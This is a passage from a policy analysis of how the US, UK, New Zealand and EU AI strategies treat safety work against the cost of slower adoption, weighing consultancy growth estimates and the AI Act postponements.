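Neither document attributes the slower path to safety rules. Public First names three bottlenecks: infrastructure for data centres, companies' awareness of what the technology can do, and digital skills. Microsoft's spokesman, Hugh Milward, singled out "planning, power, and permitting". Using the £150 billion figure to argue against safety testing would require separate evidence that testing slows the roll-out, and by how much.

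The study also contains contrary evidence. Public First asked over 1,000 senior decision-makers in British businesses how important various barriers were likely to be to using more AI. The top three were doubts about output quality (73%), unreliability (72%) and a lack of transparency (71%), which all concern whether the product works or whether anyone can tell. In a poll that Implement cites, 43% of small and medium-sized firms in the EU and 45% of large ones named concerns about reliability as a barrier, about the same shares as named regulation. These answers show which barriers managers consider important, which may differ from what stops them buying, and it is easy for a respondent to agree that a barrier matters.

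Even so, the survey and the model are hard to reconcile. If unreliability is one of the main things holding firms back, the length of the roll-out depends partly on how quickly someone makes AI reliable and proves it. Public First instead sets the adoption period at 20 or 25 years as an outside assumption, and expects the worries to "fade" as AI systems mature. They may well fade, but systems mature because people test them and fix the faults they find. A strategy that cut this work to avoid the £150 billion loss could bring about the slower roll-out.

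### Where the £400 billion came from

The best-known number in British AI policy comes from the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which says AI adoption could grow the UK economy by "an additional £400 billion by 2030". A footnote cites Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), which Google commissioned mainly to measure what its own products do for Britain. The method is an earlier form of the one in the Microsoft study. Public First used a language model to classify 17,000 tasks by how likely AI was to halve the time they took, then weighted the results by occupation and pay.

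They also assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years. For the gain to reach £400 billion by 2030, only seven years away, either Britain had to be near the fast end of that range or the full effect had to be much larger than £400 billion. Public First's later work suggests a slower start. On the 20-year curve used above, a gain of £550 billion in 2035 corresponds to about £200 billion in 2030, half the earlier figure.

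The estimate also ignores the effects on some jobs and businesses, as Ebrahimi (2023) pointed out in a news story for The National when the report came out. Nor does it account for trust, although Google's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024), a policy paper that repeats the £400 billion figure, says in its foreword that technology "will not be adopted at scale" unless people understand and trust it.

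In November 2025, the UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), part of its research on AI skills, still quoted the £400 billion figure and attributed it to the Google report. In January 2026, Smith (2026) presented the figure as a cost of inaction in *AI Skills Boost*, a post on the blog of the public body Skills England, writing that a lack of skills was "holding us back" from it. But the UK government's press release for the training programme discussed in the post gave a figure of up to £140 billion a year.

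The lower number is based on work by the OECD, which does not sell AI products. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) cites a 2025 OECD estimate that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The government translates this into £55–140 billion of extra output by 2030. The top of that range is about a third of the figure in the action plan.

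A 2026 BCG study estimates that broad use of off-the-shelf tools would raise labour productivity by 0.3 points a year and add £400 billion "over a decade". The £400 billion must be the sum of ten years' gains, because at that rate GDP would be about 3% higher after ten years, or £90 billion a year in an economy of roughly £3 trillion. Public First's figure is also £400 billion, but it is the gain in a single year, which Public First equates to annual growth of 2.6%.

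| Estimate | Paid for by | Extra growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, UK, to 2030 | Google | 2.6 |
| Public First, UK, to 2035 | Microsoft | 2 |
| OECD, UK, quoted by the UK government | OECD members | 0.4–1.3 |
| BCG, UK, 2026 to 2036 | BCG | 0.3–0.8 |
| Implement Consulting Group, euro area | Google | 0.8 gross, 0.2 net |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since some measure GDP and others productivity, and Implement counts only generative AI. BCG also leaves out future improvements in the technology, although models improve every few months, so its estimate is cautious. If AI comes to do most of people's work, all five estimates could be far too low. But a government has to choose a value for *D*, and the choice of source can change it more than sixfold. BCG adds that British productivity statistics do not yet show a clear link between growth and the use of AI.

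BCG's scenarios also suggest that the gain from AI depends on how deeply firms use it. Broad but shallow use brings in £400 billion over ten years, but the total rises to £900 billion or more if firms in the most exposed sectors rebuild their work around specialised tools. A country could therefore be among the first to adopt AI and still miss most of the gain if its firms use it only for simple tasks such as drafting emails.

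### An estimate in which rules add to growth

One official study put safety on the other side of the account. Evas (2020), in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, written for the European Parliament's research service, estimated what common EU rules on the ethics of AI would do to the economy by 2030. She compared two versions with the status quo, in which the EU took no further action:

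| Approach | Extra GDP in 2030 | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rules across the EU | €221.8 billion (1.4%) | 3.3 million |
| Coordinated rules, shared between the EU and its members | €294.9 billion (1.9%) | 4.6 million |

The study used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how a change in one part of an economy spreads to the rest through prices, wages and investment. The modellers had little data on how ethics rules would affect firms and customers, so they asked a small group of experts. They entered the answers into the model as changes in labour demand, labour supply, demand for products, investment and productivity. The expected benefits included higher social acceptance of AI, legal certainty and easier access to data across borders.

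This estimate quantifies the enabler assumption, but the number is weak. If experts expect the rules to raise demand and investment, the model will produce higher GDP. Evas calls the results "initial, indicative". Construction has the largest employment gain of any sector, at 9.3%, and it is hard to see why ethics rules for AI would help it so much. The estimate also compares joint action with separate action by member states, so part of the gain would come from replacing differing national rules with one framework, and could arise even if the rules made no system any safer.

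The delay studies have the same weakness in the opposite direction. Implement assumes a five-year delay and finds a loss, while Evas assumes that rules increase demand and finds a gain. None of these models measures how safety work changes adoption. On the curve with a 16% ceiling, a gain of 1.9% of GDP in year ten would offset that year's loss from a delay of about 15 months. Neither figure is reliable enough to base a policy on, but a minister who quotes one has no good reason to leave out the other.

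### Whether latecomers catch up

In the S-curve model, a late country always catches up because its curve levels off at the same height as everyone else's. There are serious reasons to doubt this. Implement Consulting Group claims that AI will bring a "permanently higher growth rate" as well as a higher level of productivity. If AI raised growth by 0.8 points a year indefinitely, a country that began five years late would permanently be about 4% poorer than it could have been. With the net figure of 0.2 points, the permanent loss would be 1%. But Implement's claim doesn't follow from its own adoption curve, which flattens after 20 to 25 years, ending the extra growth. Permanently higher growth would require another mechanism, such as AI that keeps speeding up research.

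Delay could also cause lasting losses because firms miss out on experience. BCG argues that firms which work with today's AI tools will find later ones easier to adopt, so those that wait fall further behind. An AI supplier with many customers earns more to spend on its next model, and engineers and investors move to where such suppliers already are. Implement reports that of 69 digital businesses worth more than $10 billion created over 30 years, only five began in Europe, and these held less than 1% of the total value. In 2023, 61 notable AI models came from the United States and 21 from the EU. The British *AI Opportunities Action Plan* relies on this reasoning when it calls a stake in advanced AI an "asymmetric bet", because investment in computing and skills is still useful if progress slows, but if progress continues, a country without its own AI companies may have little say in what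 happens.

Europe's record since the 1990s is the best historical evidence for a lasting loss. In 1995 workers in 11 euro-area countries produced 95% as much per hour as Americans, according to figures compiled by Implement Consulting Group. Over the next 15 years productivity grew by 2.3% a year in America and 1.1% in those countries, which left them about 20% behind. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed this mainly on Europe's failure to make the most of the internet. Since 2010 productivity has grown at about the same rate in both places, so the gap has stayed about the same. On a simple S-curve, it should have begun to close by now.

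The same data show that these countries spent the five decades before 1995 closing a much larger gap with the United States, using many technologies that American firms had adopted first. Latecomers can therefore catch up, but it may take a working lifetime. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of technologies over two centuries. They found that poor countries now get new inventions with a much shorter lag behind rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively they use them has grown. This suggests that limited use of technologies, more than late adoption, has kept countries poor.

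A latecomer can also adopt AI faster than the leader did, because it buys a better product and can copy what worked elsewhere. Suppose a country on the 16% curve starts five years late but takes 15 years to reach the level the leader reached in 20. The gap in year 15 is then 1.4 points instead of 6, and it closes by year 20. The total loss halves, from 80% of one year's GDP to 40%. If BCG is right that waiting makes later adoption harder, the latecomer adopts AI more slowly and the loss grows. Experience with the first AI systems probably helps most where firms have to reorganise their work, and least where they can simply switch to a better tool.

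Draghi's findings limit what we can conclude about safety work from the European case. He found that the technology sector largely explains the productivity gap with the United States, which suggests that the gap comes more from Europe's lack of companies that make digital products than from slow use of those products. Most of the gap had opened by 2008, ten years before the EU began to apply its General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that critics often blame for Europe's weakness in technology.

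A rule is more likely to cause a permanent loss if it drives away the companies that build AI than if it delays the people who use it. If a hospital spends six months testing a diagnostic tool, the supplier can keep selling it elsewhere, and the hospital can later buy the newest version. If developers move their laboratories abroad because they cannot get a licence, their engineers, investors and suppliers may follow, and repealing the rule might not bring them back.

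## How the strategies of the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand treat safety

All three governments argue that their country will lose by moving slowly, but they fear different losses. The United States is home to the leading AI developers and fears that a rival will overtake them. The United Kingdom has some developers and wants more. New Zealand expects to buy most of its AI from abroad and worries that its firms will be slow to use it. A rule that drives developers away would therefore do far more damage to the United States than to New Zealand.

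### The United States: rules as a cost, research as an aid

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the sentence "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The administration expects the winner to gain prosperity, competitiveness and national security. Inaction here means letting another country win, and the administration puts no figure on that loss. Its most concrete argument is about exports, where it warns that failing to meet foreign demand for AI would be "an unforced error" that sends other countries to America's rivals.

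Delay looks much worse if AI is a race than it does in the S-curve models, because the loser of a race may never get the prize. This is a serious argument against slowing the companies that build the most advanced models, but a weaker one against checks by the people who use those models.

The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) starts with deregulation. The administration writes that AI is far too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. The plan tells the White House budget office to work with agencies on repealing rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Agencies that fund AI projects are to consider a state's AI rules and limit its funding if those rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is to review the investigations it began under President Biden for theories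 of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The words "hinder", "burden" and "smother" describe regulation as a speed tax. But "unduly" and "unnecessarily" imply that some burdens are justified, and the administration promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It also allows federal agencies to buy a large language model only if its developer keeps it objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". A developer would need some way to show this, so the administration accepts a compliance cost where it values the result.

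The administration sees the bottleneck in benefiting from AI as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, more than a shortage of models or tools. It blames slow adoption in health care and other critical sectors partly on complicated regulation, but also on distrust or poor understanding of AI and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Supplying those standards would take more safety work, or at least clearer safety work. Testing the systems and publishing the results may also reduce distrust. The administration cites no survey for this diagnosis, so readers cannot tell how much each cause matters.

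The proposed measures fit the problem the administration identifies fairly well. It wants regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision and with relaxed or adapted rules, and it would require participants to share data and results openly. It asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to bring companies, officials and researchers together to work on national standards for AI in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. These groups would also measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. Those measurements would be more useful than another consultancy forecast for setting *D*, the loss from each month of delay.

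The administration makes its clearest case for safety work in a passage on research. It writes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they find it hard to predict what the model will do. This makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence and in "other applications where lives are at stake". The administration argues that the country would get more out of AI if researchers made breakthroughs in interpretability (explaining what goes on inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. It assigns this work to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. It also calls rigorous evaluations a critical tool for measuring reliability in regulated industries, and asks for testbeds where researchers can try out systems in secure, real-world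 settings.

This is the enabler assumption, and the placement test supports that reading. Interpretability and evaluations both appear under "Accelerate AI Innovation", in the same part of the plan as adoption. A government that saw safety only as an ethical duty would be unlikely to put them there. The resource test gives a weaker result because the passage names agencies for the research programme, which is more than most strategies do, but sets no budget or deadline.

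The administration treats regulation as a burden and technical safety research as an aid. These views can conflict over testing, where rules and research overlap. A company will pay for a thorough evaluation if a buyer, an insurer or a regulator asks for one. The administration partly accepts this when it suggests that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations to apply existing law to AI. If an agency repeals the rule that made a test result matter, it may also remove the main reason to run the test. Repealing liability rules could likewise discourage adoption, because a hospital risks less by buying an AI system if it can recover its losses from the supplier. This doesn't show that any particular American rule is worth keeping, but an agency that looks only for rules that hinder adoption will miss the ones that help it.

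### American policy after the plan

The next large step was an executive order aimed at state AI laws, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order worried officials in California, the state that has enacted the most AI regulations since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It also called for recommendations to Congress on a uniform federal policy, which the White House (2026) released on 20 March as its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the framework, unlike the Action Plan, goes beyond high-level strategy and explicitly asks Congress to legislate. Congress had not enacted the framework by July.

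People on either side of the safety debate can support a single national set of rules, since a company that has to satisfy fifty states may repeat the same work without making anything safer. Whether companies end up doing less safety work depends on what the federal rules require in place of the state ones.

In June 2026, a US executive order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, treats this as a reversal. The change is smaller than the title suggests, because the 2025 plan already had a section on evaluating the national security risks of such models, and only the waiting period is new.

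Thirty days is a short delay by the standards of the delay models. In the earlier example of a system with a useful life of ten years, a one-month delay makes up for the lost use if it raises lasting adoption from 50% to 50.4%. For a model replaced after six months, adoption would have to rise to 60%, which is much harder to achieve. But people can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the country loses only a month of the new model's improvements. The company may also need that month to finish other preparations, in which case *t* is close to zero.

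It is difficult to judge how the government uses the time. Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). Secrecy may be sensible for tests that concern weapons or hacking. But secret testing does little to reduce the distrust that the Action Plan blamed for slow adoption, because a hospital or bank cannot rely on a check without knowing what it covers.

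On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The government now wants more testing than it did in July 2025, but it still wants that testing to be voluntary, so its position in late 2026 remains close to the earlier one.

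After the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and enforcement in the coming year. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. If companies follow this advice, a system that relies on voluntary commitments may get fewer of them.

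### The United Kingdom: a bet on investment

Matt Clifford makes the British argument briefly in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. He concedes that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but judges that most experts expect rapid progress to continue. The risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing", he writes, "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". He therefore calls a stake in advanced AI an "asymmetric bet" that is useful even if progress slows.

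In this bet, Clifford compares investing too much in capacity with investing too little. The worst result of investing too much is a surplus of data centres and AI graduates. The comparison does not include harm from systems that fail in use, and does not need to, because building a data centre does not commit anyone to a particular use of it. The passage is therefore not a reason to test medical AI less, which is a separate choice. "Underpreparing" could even include doing too little safety work, although Clifford does not say so.

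Clifford argues that a country with its own leading AI companies would have influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. On this view, moving quickly helps safety, because a country that falls behind must accept whatever standards others choose. The argument has some force for a country that could plausibly produce such a company, but Clifford largely assumes that the government would have influence over the company.

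Clifford treats regulation more even-handedly than the American strategy does. He covers it in the chapter on foundations, alongside computing power, data and skills, under the heading "Enabling safe and trusted AI development and adoption through regulation, safety and assurance". He writes there that well-designed regulation and effective assurance "can fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". He also warns that ineffective regulation could hold back adoption in sectors such as medicine, and says that the government must protect citizens "without blocking the path" to AI's potential. As evidence that safety can drive growth, he cites sandboxes for financial technology start-ups and Britain's cyber security industry. Both examples concern the growth of suppliers, which is easier to observe than whether customers used the products more widely or for longer.

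Several recommendations put this into practice:

- Keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, and quickly clarify how the government will regulate such models.
- Fund regulators to build up their knowledge of AI.
- Invest significantly in new assurance tools, including government-backed ones that check whether a system performs as claimed.

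This is a clear case of the enabler assumption by the tests used here. The recommendations are specific and most name who should act, though the government would decide the funding amounts.

Clifford wants every regulator to report each year on how it has enabled growth and innovation through AI, using measures such as the time it takes to issue guidance or decide on a licence. He proposes no measure of failures prevented or systems withdrawn. A regulator that reports only its speed has an incentive to be fast, which is useful if it was slow for no good reason but harmful if it was slow because the applications were poor.

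If regulators still lack the incentive to promote innovation, Clifford suggests considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could issue pilot licences that override a sector's rules, and it would take on liability for all related risks. He recommends trying this first for specific applications and on a small scale. The liability clause would give an injured person someone to claim from, and it would give the body a reason to be careful, since the body would pay for failures. But the supplier would no longer pay for them, so it would lose one of its own reasons to test. *H*, the harm that safety work prevents, would stay the same size, but the taxpayer would pay for it.

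Clifford's advice on government purchasing has a similar gap. He wants departments to run quick, cheap pilots, evaluate them robustly, publish the results and expand the ones that work. Good evaluation at the pilot stage is safety work, and it takes little time. But he also recommends adding bureaucratic controls only as the investment grows, and a system's price is a poor guide to its risk. A cheap tool that ranks benefit claims can do more harm than an expensive one that schedules office lift repairs.

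The government commissioned the plan mainly for economic reasons. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, writes in the foreword that Britain risks falling behind the United States and China, and that economic growth and better public services depend on AI. The only large figure supporting this case is the £400 billion from a study for Google.

### What Britain has carried out

In its one-year review, published in January 2026, the government counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as met. A recommendation can count as met when a department has done what Clifford asked, such as appointing someone or publishing a plan, so the total measures activity more than effect. One recommendation with visible progress is the appointment of AI champions for major industries. The champions have since written adoption plans, and the government has responded to them.

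The British government published a roadmap for AI assurance in September 2025 and announced an £11 million fund for new tools. Clifford had asked for significant investment. The fund for assurance across the whole economy is about half the size of the £21 million fund for one health service programme, which uses AI to help read chest scans and which Clifford holds up as a good example. The assurance funding puts Britain ahead of governments that only praise safety, but it is modest for something that is supposed to drive adoption.

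In October 2025 the government also advanced the proposal for a more risk-tolerant body by asking for views on an "AI Growth Lab", a sandbox where it could temporarily relax particular rules while firms test products under supervision.

Regulation of the most advanced models went more slowly. In *NZ's AI Strategy*, a set of seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington comparing New Zealand with Britain, Knott reports that Britain's Labour government had planned a bill to make companies' voluntary agreements with the state legally binding. In February 2025, a month after Clifford had called for quick clarity, ministers delayed the bill pending trade negotiations with the United States. They had a reason to do so whether or not they thought safety slows adoption, since a small market gains little from a rule that loses it a trade deal. The delay still left developers uncertain. Around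 the same time, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Knott summarises the change as more attention to crime and national security and less to bias and free speech.

### New Zealand: risk as a barrier to adoption

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the choice as "embrace AI or risk being left behind". The sentence on the cost of inaction is in the conclusion, where MBIE does not estimate either side of the comparison. The only large figure is in the foreword, where Shane Reti, the science minister, cites research for Microsoft suggesting that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, more than 15% of GDP.

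Some of the gain from adoption would come without a strategy. MBIE reports that the share of larger businesses using AI rose from 48% to 67% in a single year, while New Zealand had no strategy. In the Green Book's terms, those firms' gains are deadweight. The case for government action is stronger for small and medium-sized firms, 68% of which had no plans to look into AI or invest in it, compared with 38% in Australia.

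MBIE organises its response around four barriers:

| Barrier | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about regulation | Promises stable, "light-touch" policy under existing laws |
| "Perceived complexity, ethics, and risk" | Publishes voluntary guidance to "demystify" AI |
| Lack of understanding and perceived value | Publishes the strategy itself |
| Lack of AI skills | Points to spending on education and to training schemes |

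The row on risk uses the word "perceived", but MBIE lists substantial concerns there about privacy, the security of data and business processes, bias, and human oversight of critical decisions. An explanation is enough for a firm that has these concerns because it misunderstood the technology, but if the firm understood it well, someone has to improve the system or check it. MBIE provides for the explanation and leaves the safety work to firms. Its guidance asks them to assess risks, plan for failures and keep a person involved in big decisions, but nobody checks that they do.

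New Zealand's strategy comes close to omitting safety, and some of its language treats safety as a drag on speed. Reti promises policies that "enable rather than constrain innovation", and MBIE aims to remove barriers to adoption "wherever possible". The strategy commits to updating laws when new risks arise. It also adopts the OECD's AI principles, which include robustness, security and safety, but stresses that they require no regulation beyond existing law. It includes no testing programme, reliability research or assurance fund. A small country can defend this choice because it will use models that larger countries have already tested, and duplicating that work would waste money. But other countries have not tested how those models perform on New Zealand's farms, in its clinics and with its Māori population, and MBIE says the country is good at this kind of adaptation.

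MBIE took a different approach in an earlier draft, where it wrote that AI "will only deliver benefits" if people use it "safely and effectively", and that building security in from the start makes firms more attractive to investors and customers. Both claims express the enabler assumption. MBIE also promised "guardrails where needed", a refresh of the actions in 2026 and indicators of success, including business use of AI and the country's place in an international ranking. The published strategy contains none of these promises. None of the indicators concerned safety, but without them it is hard to tell whether the strategy works.

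### The reasons ministers gave, and an objection

In MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the Cabinet paper that proposed the strategy, Reti argued that businesses are best placed to decide how to use AI, and that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already apply to it. He said New Zealand's rules should be "no more restrictive" than those of comparable OECD countries. He also acknowledged the strategy's signalling value, noting that New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 and 35th of 36 in two international indices, and that having a strategy is a criterion in many such indices. The paper involved no new money or changes to the law, although many of the outside groups that officials consulted had asked for more policy and more investment.

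Reti told Cabinet that New Zealanders had the second-highest level of concern about AI products among 32 countries in a 2024 survey, and that they would need to develop trust in AI. Yet the published strategy does not list low public trust among its four barriers. Where the strategy mentions public acceptance, MBIE expects the government's "signal of support" to increase that acceptance. This is an attempt to raise trust without changing the AI systems.

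The Privacy Commissioner objected in a comment printed in the Cabinet paper. The Commissioner supported the aim of using AI, but thought the barriers reflected uncertainty about risks and rules, and that the strategy missed the chance to consider those risks fully. In a survey of 47 countries, New Zealanders were the least likely to have a high acceptance of AI, and four out of five did not think current regulation was adequate. No one had analysed where existing laws worked well and where gaps were causing public concern. The Commissioner did not want a special AI law, and suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step. The Commissioner's position is a moderate version of the enabler assumption. The office has an interest in stronger privacy law, but it has better survey evidence for its position than the strategy offers for its own approach.

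Knott questions whether AI regulation affects business confidence at all. Most rules for generative AI would probably fall on the companies that provide it, many of them foreign giants, and Knott asks for examples of rules that would burden a New Zealand firm that only uses it. Australia has regulated large technology companies more actively than New Zealand, according to Knott, and its small firms are keener on AI by MBIE's own figures. This comparison cannot show that regulation helps, because Australia's laws deal mostly with news and social media and the two surveys may have asked different questions, but it does make it harder to blame regulation for New Zealand's lag.

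### Checking the claim that supportive countries "consistently outperform"

MBIE bases its approach on the empirical claim that countries with clear strategies and supportive frameworks "consistently outperform those with fragmented or restrictive approaches". It cites the cluster analysis by Denford and colleagues, which does not support this claim.

Denford and colleagues rate 34 national AI strategies on six attributes, based only on the topics each strategy covers. They do not classify countries as supportive or restrictive. A high rating for governance means that a government discusses matters such as security, regulation, risk and intellectual property, but it shows little about how strict that government's rules are. Every country in the sample has a strategy, so the analysis cannot compare countries with and without one.

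Their measure of performance also has problems. They correlate the ratings with the Global AI Index, which combines 111 indicators of things like talent, infrastructure, research and investment, but does not measure how many firms use AI. The index also includes the government's own strategy and spending commitments, so a country scores better partly for having an ambitious strategy.

The individual results are mixed. Countries rated medium for governance did better on infrastructure than those rated high or low, and the medium group's strategies cover regulation, security and risk. Countries that wrote a lot about ethics, bias, transparency and trust in algorithms scored lower on "operating environment", which covers regulation and public opinion. That result is the most favourable to MBIE, but Denford and colleagues suggest the reverse causation, in which governments facing a sceptical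 public have to put more effort into policy. They also find that countries with little focus on public services do worse on research and investment, and conclude that governments should lead in adopting AI, a conclusion MBIE could fairly have cited.

The ranking by completeness does not support MBIE's claim either. The United States, which rated high on all six attributes, was then among the countries most concerned with AI's dangers. Canada rated low on all six, including governance. Denford and colleagues worry that China could extend its lead while Western countries build guardrails, which is similar to MBIE's claim, but this is a judgement about two approaches that they do not test. Their correlations come from a single comparison of countries, so they cannot show that anything happens "consistently".

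The analysis lists New Zealand among the countries that already had a strategy, while Reti writes in his foreword that it was the only OECD country without one. Knott noticed this contradiction and a second problem. MBIE cites an American congressional report for the claim that stable and supportive rules make businesses more likely to invest in AI, but Knott could not find that claim in the report. MBIE says that it used AI for research and drafting and that officials reviewed the results. Nobody has shown that AI caused the faulty citation, but a reviewer who opened the source would have caught it. The claim may still be true, but MBIE has no evidence for it here, and the claim is the strategy's only cross-country evidence that restrictive rules hold countries back.

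### What New Zealand has done since

The New Zealand government has funded AI adoption through a pilot scheme of NZ$15,000 grants for small businesses, which it extended by six months to mid-2027, according to interest.co.nz's *Small business AI grants scheme extended to mid-2027* (2026). The grants go to the firms that MBIE identified as lagging.

*MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports from official documents that the ministry stopped work on an AI policy in March 2026. In the same month, it received advice to expand the use of AI "across all common processes" and first tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. Staff had commented on the policy, raising concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori control over data, but the ministry did not tell them it had dropped the policy. Treating AI as ordinary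 business can be reasonable if ordinary controls cover it, but it fits poorly with the strategy's promise that government would demonstrate "responsible governance practices that the private sector can emulate".

New Zealand's political parties also disagree about the light-touch approach. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the opposition Labour Party promised an AI office, an online safety regulator, and new rules on copyright and data centres if it won the coming election. MBIE had told businesses that stability was the main thing the government could offer them. Businesses would get more stability from a moderately stricter policy that both parties would keep than from a light-touch one that Labour intends to replace.

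| | Assumption about safety | Evidence cited | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Regulation is a speed tax; technical research, standards and evaluations are aids to adoption | Rivalry with other countries; no estimate of the cost of slow adoption and no survey of its causes | Order against state laws (December 2025); proposals to Congress (March 2026); voluntary assessment of up to 30 days before release (June 2026); testing framework unpublished as of September 2026 |
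| United Kingdom | Good regulation and assurance aid adoption; bad regulation slows it | £400 billion estimate from a study for Google; financial technology sandboxes and the cyber security industry | 38 of 50 recommendations met after a year, by the government's count; £11 million for assurance; consultation on a sandbox that relaxes rules; bill on advanced models delayed |
| New Zealand | Close to omission; risk appears mainly as a perception that holds firms back | NZ$76 billion estimate from research for Microsoft; Denford and colleagues, who do not support the claim | Voluntary guidance; grants for small businesses; MBIE's AI policy abandoned in March 2026 |

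## How the strategies of the European Union, Canada, China, India and Japan treat safety

The European Union and China have binding AI-specific rules, while Canada, India and Japan rely mainly on voluntary measures and on laws that apply to every technology. All five governments write that safety or trust helps a country adopt AI, so their differences appear mostly when a safeguard threatens to slow progress. The EU has faced the choice between safeguards and speed most openly, because it passed its law before it began to worry about the law's drawbacks.

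### The European Union: safety as a selling point

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes at the start of its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) that the race for leadership in AI is "far from over" and that Europe must work faster in five areas: computing power, data, adoption in industry, skills, and compliance with the AI Act.

The AI Act, a 2024 law, bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and requires developers of "high-risk" systems to meet detailed standards for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. In the action plan, the Commission argues that the Act makes European AI safe and of the highest quality, which is "a selling point for European providers" and "drives the uptake of AI".

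This applies the enabler assumption to sellers as well as users. The passage cites no evidence of sales won or customers reassured. The Commission also credits the Act with creating a single market, where a developer follows one set of rules instead of 27. That benefit is more plausible, but like part of the gain Evas estimated, it comes from common rules rather than safer systems.

The Commission sounds more anxious elsewhere in the same chapter. It writes that the Act's success will depend mainly on how workable the rules are, and it asks companies where "regulatory uncertainty is hindering the development and adoption of AI". It promises to have the supporting measures ready in time. It also says the EU should, in principle, gain experience with the new rules before considering any further AI legislation.

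Six months later, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) focused on adoption. At the time, 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. The Commission committed about €1 billion and asked companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve and weighing its benefits and risks.

The health chapter treats safety work as part of adoption. The Commission lists doctors' and nurses' limited trust in AI among the barriers, along with poor data and a lack of skills. It plans screening centres that will test AI tools on local patients and produce evidence for clinicians, and a network of experts who will write guidelines on local validation and on monitoring after deployment. Staff can reject a tool if these tests show that it performs badly in their hospital, so any rise in trust would be based on evidence. The Commission also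 wants medical devices to reach the market faster "without compromising safety", but doesn't explain how it would do both.

A later section, "Ensuring trust in the European market", describes a help desk, an online compliance checker and guidelines, all meant to help companies understand the AI Act. The Commission reports that uncertainty and a lack of guidance are the biggest obstacles to implementing the Act and are "slowing down AI uptake". It presents the companies' complaint as one about unclear rules. Within weeks, it also took up the separate question of whether the rules are too strict.

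### The Digital Omnibus: postponing the duties

In November 2025, nine months before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to postpone them until standards or other tools were available. The Commission said that member states were late in naming the authorities and inspection bodies that would enforce the Act, and that the technical standards on how developers could comply did not exist. It warned that these delays could raise compliance costs significantly and slow innovation.

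According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

A developer who follows an official standard can presume that its system complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess which tests will satisfy an inspector, and may have to repeat them when the standard arrives. This would make *t* larger than necessary, and the extra months would prevent little harm, so someone who thinks the benefits of safety work outweigh its drawbacks could still support postponement.

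In some of its other proposals, which had little to do with missing standards, the Commission treated the duties themselves as burdens. It wanted to drop a requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI, and ask governments to encourage such training instead. It also wanted to no longer require developers to register a system that falls in a high-risk area but that they have judged to be low-risk.

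The Commission did no impact assessment because, it said, there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But the Parliament and the member states found alternatives for the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which fixes the new dates instead of tying them to the standards and keeps a weaker training duty on companies. They could also have kept the old dates only for the most dangerous uses. The Commission left out such alternatives and compared its plan only with doing nothing, a mistake the Green Book warns British officials about.

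The new law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| A regulatory sandbox in every member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
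| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

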